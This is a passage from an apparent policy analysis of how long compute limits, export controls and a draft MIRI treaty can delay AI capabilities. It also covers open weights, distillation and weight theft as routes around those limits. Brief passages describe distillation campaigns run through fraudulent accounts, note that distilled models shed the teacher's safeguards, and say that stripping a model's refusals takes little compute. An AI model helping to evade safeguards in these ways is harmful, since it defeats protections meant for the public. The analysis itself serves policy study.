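The discussion so far covers only training compute. Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them work through many intermediate steps before they answer. According to an estimate cited in the Epoch AI review, the first of these reasoning models did about as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. That counts as a tenfold fall in the training requirement, but some of the compute needed has moved from training to use.

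Scher checked his trend by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, a reasoning model, used about a tenth of the training compute of a model released seven and a half months earlier and scored higher on the tests. But it cost more to run on the tests because it used many more words to reach each answer.

How much running costs limit an attacker depends on how often the attacker needs the model. Scher argues that these costs are usually too small to stop anyone, and cites a study in which a language model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Someone who wants instructions for one pathogen could pay a hundred times that. Shah replied that running costs do matter for much of the work that is worth paying for today. They matter even more to a state that wants to run millions of AI workers. A threshold based on training compute is therefore a worse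 guide to what a model can do than it was in 2023, and a regulator who uses a test score instead should fix how much compute the model may spend on each answer.

### Small models for biology

The rates above describe language models, which need a great deal of compute partly because they learn about many subjects. A program that learns one narrow subject can need far less. Google DeepMind's original AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 10^20 FLOP to train. That is a millionth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. A single H100 running at a third of its peak speed could do that much computation in three or four days.

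No chip control can keep a model the size of AlphaFold from a university, a company or a moderately rich individual. AlphaFold isn't a weapon, and predicting a protein's shape is a long way from designing a virus that spreads. But a narrow model that could help design one might need only a little more compute, in which case the fixed-capability condition would already have failed when the rule was written.

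Specialised models mostly help people who already know what to ask and have a laboratory to use the answer in. General models are dangerous because they can explain the steps to a beginner. A government worried about biological weapons therefore needs a separate stand-in and starting figure for each kind of model, and a compute limit is likely to be useful only for general models. Specialised models are more often limited by experimental data than by compute, and governments may be able to restrict the most dangerous data sets directly.

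## Calculating how long a compute limit delays a capability

A government that has a starting figure and a yearly rate can estimate how long a compute limit will keep an actor from a capability. Let R be the compute that the capability requires today and g, as before, the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Let C be the compute that the actor can put into one training run today, and s the factor by which its hardware grows each year, so that it can use C × s^t after t years. The actor reaches the capability after T years, when it has as much compute as the capability requires:

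R / g^T = C × s^T

Rearranging gives (g × s)^T = R / C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(R / C) / ln(g × s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. R / C is the actor's shortfall, and g × s is how fast the shortfall shrinks. If an actor has an eighth of the compute it needs and the shortfall halves every year, it has to wait three years.

### The November 2026 threshold as a ceiling

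BIS's rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre give Chinese companies up to 12 million TPP of computing power without a licence. Officials will consider applications for more case by case, so this isn't a hard limit, and Chinese companies also have other chips. If BIS refused every application and one company had nothing else to train on, it could use about 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, by National Law Review's arithmetic.

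An H100 can do about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so say they manage 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, which gives

C = 758 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An efficient developer can do a lot with that much compute. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. A company with 758 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, which would take the same 758 chips more than four and a half years.

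Suppose a capability requires 10^26 FLOP today. The company's shortfall is a factor of about 43, and ln 43 is about 3.76. The ceiling doesn't rise, so s = 1. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then T = 3.76 / ln 3, or about 3.4 years. The table shows the same calculation for four of the estimates of g in the previous section.

| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | Delay under the ceiling | Added by halving the ceiling once | Delay if the ceiling halves every year |
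|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 years | 7.6 months | 9.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.1 years | 4.6 months | 3.4 years |
| 16-fold | 1.4 years | 3 months | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.9 years | 2 months | 1.1 years |

Researchers have defended every value of g in the table, so the same ceiling might delay the capability by more than three years or by less than one. An error in R changes the delay less. If the capability needed only 10^25 FLOP, the delay would be shorter by 2.1 years at g = 3 and by about seven months at g = 60.

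The limit causes only part of this delay. A company that could have afforded only 10,000 H100s would have had about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so at g = 3 it would have waited 1.1 years even without the limit. The limit therefore adds 2.3 of the 3.4 years. In general, if C_0 is the compute the actor would have had without the limit, and its hardware doesn't grow in either case, the limit adds ln(C_0 / C) / ln g. This is less than T whenever the actor couldn't have trained the model today even without the limit.

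Training with shorter numbers could also shorten the delay, because chips process them faster, though with less precision. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes, so an H100 has the same TPP with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, even though it does about twice as many operations per second. Developers already train this way. A company that did so under the ceiling would double C, which would shorten the delay by as much as halving the ceiling would lengthen it.

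The company can also run its chips for longer than 90 days. A longer run delivers more compute, so the company can start it earlier, but it also finishes later after the start. If the company can't change methods in the middle of a run, and c is the compute its chips deliver in a year, then a run lasting d years finishes after

ln(R / (c × d)) / ln g + d

years from now. This is shortest when d = 1 / ln g. At g = 60 the best run lasts about three months, so the 90-day assumption is about right. At g = 3 it lasts 11 months, and the company would have its model in about 3.1 years instead of 3.7 (the 3.4 years in the table plus the 90 days of training).

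The formula also assumes that methods improve smoothly, though some improvements come all at once. By a 2024 estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At g = 3, an equally good invention tomorrow would shorten the delay by 1.8 years, to about 1.6.

The strongest reason to expect a longer delay is that a company with few chips may benefit less from new methods than the field as a whole. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's most valuable improvements work best at large scale. If the compute the company needs for a capability fell threefold a year while the field's fell ninefold, the company would take two years to match one year of the field's progress, so its delay would be twice as long as the field's rate implies.

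### What tightening buys

Halving the ceiling doubles the shortfall, which adds ln 2 to the numerator of the formula. With s still equal to 1, the extra delay is ln 2 / ln g years, or 7.6 months at g = 3 and two months at g = 60. This expression doesn't include R or C, so each halving adds the same delay for any capability the actor hasn't reached yet.

But each halving is harder to enforce than the last. The first would lower the ceiling from 758 H100s to 379, and an order of that size would still be noticeable. After five, the ceiling would be 24, close to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Together, the five halvings would add a little over three years of delay at g = 3 and ten months at g = 60. At the higher rate, the delay may not justify policing universities worldwide.

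Loosening a limit also shortens the delay by less than people might expect. Doubling the ceiling removes the same 7.6 months or two months that halving it would add. A government that expects g to be high shouldn't spend much diplomatic effort on whether the threshold is 12 million or 20 million TPP, at least if its goal is to delay a fixed capability.

Lowering the ceiling every year, unlike lowering it once, changes s. If the ceiling halves each year, then s = 1/2 and the shortfall shrinks by a factor of g / 2 a year instead of g. At g = 3, this lengthens the delay from 3.4 years to 9.3, though by then the ceiling would be about one chip. At g = 60, it adds about ten weeks. To keep the capability out of reach indefinitely, the government would have to divide the ceiling by g every year, so that g × s = 1 and the shortfall never shrinks. Starting from 758 H100s, the ceiling would fall to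 nine chips after four years at g = 3, or to three chips after two years at g = 16.

A government can also choose a delay of T years and calculate the ceiling it requires, which is R / g^T. For a five-year delay to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the ceiling would be about 134 H100s at g = 3 and four at g = 6. At g = 16 it would be a small fraction of one chip, so no ceiling could delay the capability by five years.

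A yearly reduction also has to apply to chips the actor is already using. This is possible with rented computing power, since the data centre can stop serving the customer. But if a company bought its 758 H100s while the ceiling allowed it, it still has them when the ceiling falls to 379. An export control that affects only new sales can stop s from rising above 1, but it can't push s much below 1 unless the old chips break.

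### Hampton's estimate for China

Hampton made a rough estimate of this kind in January 2025. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and Hampton used that threshold as a stand-in for a dangerous capability. He wrote that China might reach the equivalent "within a few years" through better algorithms, without access to advanced chips.

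He put no date on it, but his article contains the figures the formula needs. He cites research finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight to nine months, so g is about 2.5 to 2.8. For the compute available in China, we can use the couple of thousand chips behind 01.AI's Yi-Lightning. If we generously count these as 2,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they deliver about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10^26 threshold is about 16 times higher, a gap that four halvings would close in 32 to 36 months. China would then reach the threshold's equivalent between September 2027 and January 2028, which is a reasonable reading of "a few years".

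At g = 16, the four halvings would have taken a year, and China would have reached the capability in about January 2026. The difference of nearly two years comes entirely from g. Hampton also says that a single breakthrough by Chinese researchers could put them on a faster path than the United States, though he thinks this is unlikely.

Whatever value of g is used, the estimate gives a date for reaching the equivalent of the 10^26-operation threshold without showing what a model at that level could do. As far as outsiders knew, nobody had trained a model with that many operations when the White House chose the number, so nobody could say what such a model would be able to do. Hampton says explicitly that the threshold is only a proxy.

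### MIRI's draft agreement

Since T is proportional to 1 / ln g, slowing research can delay a capability as much as removing chips. If research took two years to make the gains it used to make in one, the delay would double. To double the delay by limiting hardware alone, a government would have to square the shortfall, which would lower the ceiling from 758 H100s to about 18.

Some proposals for international control therefore go beyond chips. The main provision of an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, was a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) added limits on clusters of chips and on AI research itself in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know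 how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. This is a fixed-capability goal that applies to everyone, including the United States and China, which would lead the agreement.

The draft has four rules on training:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Developers have already published many such models and can't recall them.
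- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must show them its code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP are free of controls.

The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would make it illegal to train many existing models again. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. If a dangerous capability now requires 10^26 FLOP, the buffer is a factor of 100. By the formula, continued research would use it up in 4.2 years at g = 3 and 1.1 years at g = 60.

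The draft would also require any group of linked chips with more processing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them. Sixteen H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, take 7.3 days to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24. An undeclared cluster could therefore reach the level where monitoring starts, but would take impractically long to do a prohibited run.

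A limit of 16 chips is far stricter than any export control, but by itself it would not delay a capability for decades. On the assumptions of the earlier example, 16 H100s deliver about 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. The limit would delay a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today by 6.9 years at g = 3, 2.7 years at g = 16 and 1.9 years at g = 60. A 20-year delay would require g to fall to about 1.5.

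Scher and colleagues don't give these figures, but they make the same argument with a g of 3. The size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would shrink threefold each year, so after three years the limit would have fallen from 16 chips to less than one. They expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They also worry about sudden jumps like the Transformer and new approaches to AI that need much less compute than today's.

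This is their case for restricting research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". The draft would restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across scattered small clusters, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. The chip restrictions would hold down s as well as g. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

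Some of the thresholds may also have to come down over time. Instead of setting a schedule, Scher and colleagues give this job to a technical body, which could test new models to see how capable a model a given amount of compute can now produce. Its director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore block a lasting reduction, leaving the old threshold in place while methods improved. This veto is a serious defect in a limit that depends on regular tightening, though it is hard to imagine either country giving it up.

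### Can anyone verify it?

Inspectors can find big data centres because a building that draws as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, but small ones would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They still propose a limit of 16 chips and may want it lower.

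*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce such agreements, is more pessimistic about cases where a government actively hides its chips. Inspectors could find most clusters down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody concealed them, but they couldn't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. On the same assumptions as before, hidden clusters of that size would deliver about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 30 to 300 times the most that the draft allows for a training run. A state willing to cheat would therefore be limited by how many chips it could hide, and the limit of 16 would mostly constrain those who comply.

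The study finds it easier to track new chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them and inspectors can follow them from the factory. Known chips are also easier, since inspectors can monitor them one by one, whatever the threshold is. A regime that started before a government built a secret stock would therefore have a much better chance of working than one that started after. Scher and colleagues don't think large secret facilities exist today, but they expect governments to want them once they see what AI could do for their military power.

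Research is harder to inspect than chips because it can happen anywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they cite a common belief that a few hundred of these are critical. They propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in risky organisations, and paying and protecting whistleblowers. Precedents from the nuclear age include a centre that has kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work since 1994. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the advances listed in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Under the chip rules, someone could legally do that work without declaring a cluster.

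*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a way to catch some forbidden research done on small secret clusters. A cheat would still want a big cluster to train the final model, and inspectors would be watching the big clusters. If they reviewed the code and data of every large run, they could spot a new method even if they had missed the research behind it. The approved list in Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar purpose. This seems to be the best answer to small-scale research, as long as the final run needs a cluster that inspectors know about. It wouldn't need one if a state had 10,000 hidden chips, or if the new method was good enough to work on 16 chips.

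### Can anyone enforce it?

Even perfect inspection would only tell other governments that someone had broken the rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft lists responses ranging from sanctions and visa bans to targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. All joint decisions need both the United States and China to agree, so if either broke the rules, the other would have to act alone. The threat of attack would then be much the same as it is without an agreement, except that the attacker would have better evidence.

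Governments might also have little time to respond to a breakout. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can continue using existing AI models. A government breaking out with 100,000 H100s could do a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month. The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a government planning to build superintelligence first would be unlikely to give it. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories instead, which might make a breakout take a decade or more. They decided that the benefits of existing AI justified the risk, because they trust inspectors to catch a breakout early and governments to stop it.

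Countries outside the agreement are another difficulty. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if the United States and China both stopped, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the agreement has to deny chips to countries that stay out and make joining attractive by letting members use chips under supervision.

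Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would require the United States to give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They respond that a private company racing to superintelligence is more likely to produce a tyranny than these government powers are, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Much of their case depends on accepting that premise about extinction. A government that only wanted to delay AI-assisted cyberattacks by two years could hardly justify policing research worldwide, and would have to accept the shorter delays that a limit on chips can give.

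No government has shown the political will for such an agreement, as its authors acknowledge. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. In November 2025 they judged that the full plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. But the thresholds get weaker the longer governments wait, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives as one reason to set them low. If governments adopted the same numbers two years late, a 10^24 FLOP run would produce what 9 × 10^24 would have produced at the start if g is 3, or 2.6 × 10^26 if g is 16. To compensate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two in the first case and to a sixteenth of a chip in the second, which is less processing power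 than most home computers have.

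## Ways to get a capability without a large training run

Every delay calculated so far assumes that an actor has to train the model itself. Often it doesn't. It can download a model that somebody else has published, train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, or steal one. Even if the estimates behind T are right, T is therefore only an upper bound on the delay, because the actor has the capability as soon as the quickest route opens:

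actual delay = min(T, T_published, T_copied, T_stolen)

where each term is the time until that route would work.

The company with 758 H100s would need 3.4 years to be able to train a certain model at g = 3. If a developer with more chips publishes an equally good model after eight months, the company waits only eight months, and so does a criminal group that could never have trained a model itself.

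### Published weights

Somebody who downloads a model's weights still needs hardware to run it, mainly chips with enough memory to hold every parameter. This is true even of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, because the next word may need different ones. Developers can store a parameter in one byte, and users can compress it to half a byte with some loss of accuracy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows what models of different sizes need, leaving out the extra working memory a model uses while it runs.

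| Model | Parameters | H100s at 8 bits | H100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG, 2025) | 32 billion | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.AI, November 2026) | about 750 billion | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 20 | 10 |
| GLM-5.5 (Z.AI, unreleased) | about 3 trillion | 38 | 19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was the world's largest open-weight model at release, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Stored at 4 bits per weight, it would fit on two standard servers of eight H100s each, with room left for working memory. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, the same number, without declaring them.

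The amount of hardware needed to run a model at a given level of performance is also falling. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports Z.AI's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If true, this cuts the memory needed roughly threefold, but the company was describing its own model, which it had released three days earlier.

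Smaller models fit on a home computer. Epoch AI found that a top gaming card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a test of very hard science questions in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, which can run on the card, scored 74% the following July. Developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. The comparison ends in August 2025. It relies mostly on short questions and users' ratings, so small models may be further behind at long tasks, such as breaking into a company's network. Users with bigger machines wait less, because by Epoch AI's measure the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026.

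Adapting a published model can take a few chips or many, depending on the goal. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into training the original model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Cursor was trying to improve on Kimi K2.5, but someone who only wanted to weaken a model's refusals would need much less compute.

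Chip controls cannot undo the release of a model's parameters, which Pilz and colleagues describe as irreversible. By contrast, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still refuse requests and close accounts. Useful controls therefore act before release, by limiting what developers may publish and the chips they train with. Some evidence suggests that chip limits delay developers that publish their models. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for an article in The Business Times. That would delay everyone waiting to download its next model, unless another developer publishes one first.

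The United States could also try to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the country. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the government had not banned them outright by mid-October 2026. A ban might protect American companies from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one in another country.

### Distillation

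In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It can also get a developer round a compute limit if the teacher belongs to someone else, who has already done the large training run.

If the student is already a good model, the extra training can take very little compute. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples, which they used to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them took

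6 × (72 × 10^9) × (10,750 × 2,000) ≈ 9 × 10^18 FLOP

which is about six and a half hours' work for one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. (The model would need several chips to hold it, so in practice a few chips would share the work.) Alibaba had already spent far more on the original model.

If distillation divides the compute that a capability requires by d, it shortens the delay by ln d / ln g years. A tenfold saving would remove 2.1 years at g = 3 and ten months at g = 16. Nobody has measured d for a dangerous capability. The higher estimates of g probably include some distillation already, because many of the small, efficient models they are based on were distilled from larger ones, so subtracting the full saving from a delay calculated at g = 60 would probably count some of it twice.

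A student also needs a teacher that already has the skill and will demonstrate it. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation can therefore keep a rival close behind the frontier, but it probably can't put the rival in front. This limit helps with the frontier-relative goal but hardly at all with the fixed-capability goal, since the student can still reach the dangerous level some months later. The teacher may refuse dangerous requests, but a student that has learned to write software well can also use that skill for attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that a student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards.

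### Accusations and replies in 2026

Distillation became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about companies "appropriating and repackaging American innovation".

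The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September, it put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The two periods overlap in May and June, so either most of the later total came in July or Anthropic's first count missed most of the traffic.

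The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were conducting "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. He also conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had extracted. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek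 used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain the discrepancy, though the agencies don't say so.

The replies came mostly from the Chinese government and academics. China's embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and the commerce ministry later called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. The developers have said less. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions, and some Chinese developers have privately asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised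 collection.

Researchers at Fudan University make the fullest Chinese case. They see a double standard, because Stanford and Berkeley also built models from GPT outputs, and Cursor built a product on Chinese weights without at first saying so. The Cursor example is weaker than the others, because Moonshot had published those weights for people to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. The researchers' argument that a model's answers don't reveal how it works inside is stronger. For example, DeepSeek could not have got its more efficient ways of handling memory by questioning Claude.

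### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The numbers of exchanges can't resolve the disagreement, because they measure how much the developers collected and not how much it helped them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions on the companies but accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one of them. ChinaTalk's rough estimate of how far Chinese developers would lag without American work to follow implies that following closes about half of that lag, but this includes every kind of following, not only distillation.

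A better test began in the autumn, when American companies made distillation harder. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese releases should slip. In October, Anthropic reported that its new safeguards were leaving distillers with 90% to 99% less data. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, partly because of the safeguards, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. This evidence concerns one model and comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month. The November rule on remote computing also took effect at about the same time, so either it or the safeguards could cause later delays.

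### Controls on distillation

*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that export controls on chips don't cover unauthorised distillation. Anthropic, which favours strict controls, argues that they limit it anyway, because extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips. This seems only partly right. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 300 billion tokens, or 3% of the 10 trillion in the earlier example of a training run. Anthropic's chips produced the answers, and training the student on those answers once would take its developer little compute. Chips matter more for building a good student to begin with, and for reinforcement learning, in which a student attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from its successes.

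The agencies mainly advise American developers to look for unusual patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing such information in the spring, but lawyers' worries about antitrust law limited how much they exchanged. Altering answers also does harm if the developer suspects the wrong customer.

Congress is considering penalties, and a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, create a public list of them, and let the president impose sanctions without requiring them. The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it, but by mid-October it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Penalties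 would also be hard to apply to the next step, because once one company publishes a model that learned from an American one, other Chinese developers can build on it without contacting an American company. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade".

### Theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets the model itself, with no lag or loss of quality. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits, which fits on a portable hard drive. To run it, the thief needs the same hardware as someone who downloads a published model, so a limit on training compute has no effect. Protection against theft depends on the security of the companies that hold the weights. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign thieves, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military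 to adopt AI faster*.

Stolen weights may spread less than published ones, since a government that steals a model has a strong reason to keep it to itself. But others may then not know that the controls have stopped delaying that government. Without the compute to train a successor, the government falls behind again at the rate the frontier advances. A single theft can therefore permanently defeat a control meant to keep a capability out of reach, but only temporarily defeat one meant to keep rivals behind.

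### Having a model and using it at scale

The hardware figures so far are for one copy of a model. One copy is enough to possess a capability, but using it at scale takes many more chips. The amount of work an actor can get done is

tasks per day = chips × tokens per chip per second × 86,400 / tokens per task

Some invented numbers show the difference. Say a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token it produces. At about two operations per parameter, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so an H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed produces about 500 tokens a second. Say a long piece of reasoning, such as searching a large program for a flaw, takes a million tokens. Sixteen H100s could then do about 690 such tasks a day, and the November ceiling of 758 chips would allow about 33,000. A million tasks a day would take about 23,000 chips.

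A ceiling like that limits a government that wants to analyse a whole population's communications, or a gang that wants to attack thousands of companies at once, but it doesn't stop somebody who wants a model's help with only one pathogen. Oversight of large compute users can therefore still work against large-scale uses after many people have the model. This is one reason Pilz and colleagues recommend it, though they expect it to address the most severe risks only "for a time".

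An attacker can pay a company to run a model instead of owning the chips. DeepSeek sold V4-Pro's output for $3.48 per million tokens, so 10,000 of the invented tasks would cost about $35,000. But whoever runs the model can see the requests and refuse them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes adding controls on who can run queries, which queries they can run and at what scale to the limits on chips. These controls would work best for closed models, because if a model is published, a customer refused by one company can go to another, possibly in a country with no such rules.

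Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Part of that fall probably came from newer chips and lower profit margins, so the same 16 H100s wouldn't do ten times as many tasks two years later, but they would do more. A fixed cap on chips therefore also becomes less effective at limiting how much a country can use a capability, though later than it does at keeping the country from having it. The ratio of compute between two countries matters for longer, because cheaper tokens help both. A rival that had stolen or downloaded the leader's model would therefore still be at a disadvantage because of the ninefold American lead in compute that Parrack describes.

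## Measuring how far a rival is behind

To check whether a control is keeping a rival behind, a government has to measure the gap. Analysts use four main measures. The first is how many months ago the leading models scored what the rival's best model scores now. The others are the compute behind each side's largest training runs, each side's share of the world's installed AI chips, and how widely people use each side's models. The results can differ widely, even for the same model in the same month.

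DeepSeek published V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model did about as well as American models that were two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and put V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills, and got different estimates of the lag from short tasks and from a long simulated attack. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4-Pro, less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

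| Yardstick | Lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro at its release |
|---|---|
| Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Training compute | More than 3 years |

### What a lag in months means

Even if tests measured capability perfectly, people could still define the lag differently. Suppose an American model released in January scores 150 and remains the best American model until June, when a new one scores 156. In August a Chinese company releases a model that scores 150. The lag is seven months if counted from when an American model first reached that score, or two months if counted from when a better American model came out.

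Epoch AI uses the second definition. CAISI and AISI usually name the American model that a Chinese model resembles and measure the lag from the American model's release, which is closer to the first definition. This probably explains part of why Epoch's lags are shorter than CAISI's.

A rival's lag also depends on the date of measurement. It is smallest on the day the rival releases a new model, then grows by a day every day until the rival releases a better one. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a score on the Artificial Analysis index that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. That figure counts back from GLM-5.2's release. Counting back from mid-September would have given 6.4 months if no better open model had appeared by then.

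Epoch AI averaged the lag of open-weight models over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so that the result would not depend on release days. It scored models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

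The four-month lag depends on a generous rule. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the lag to six months.

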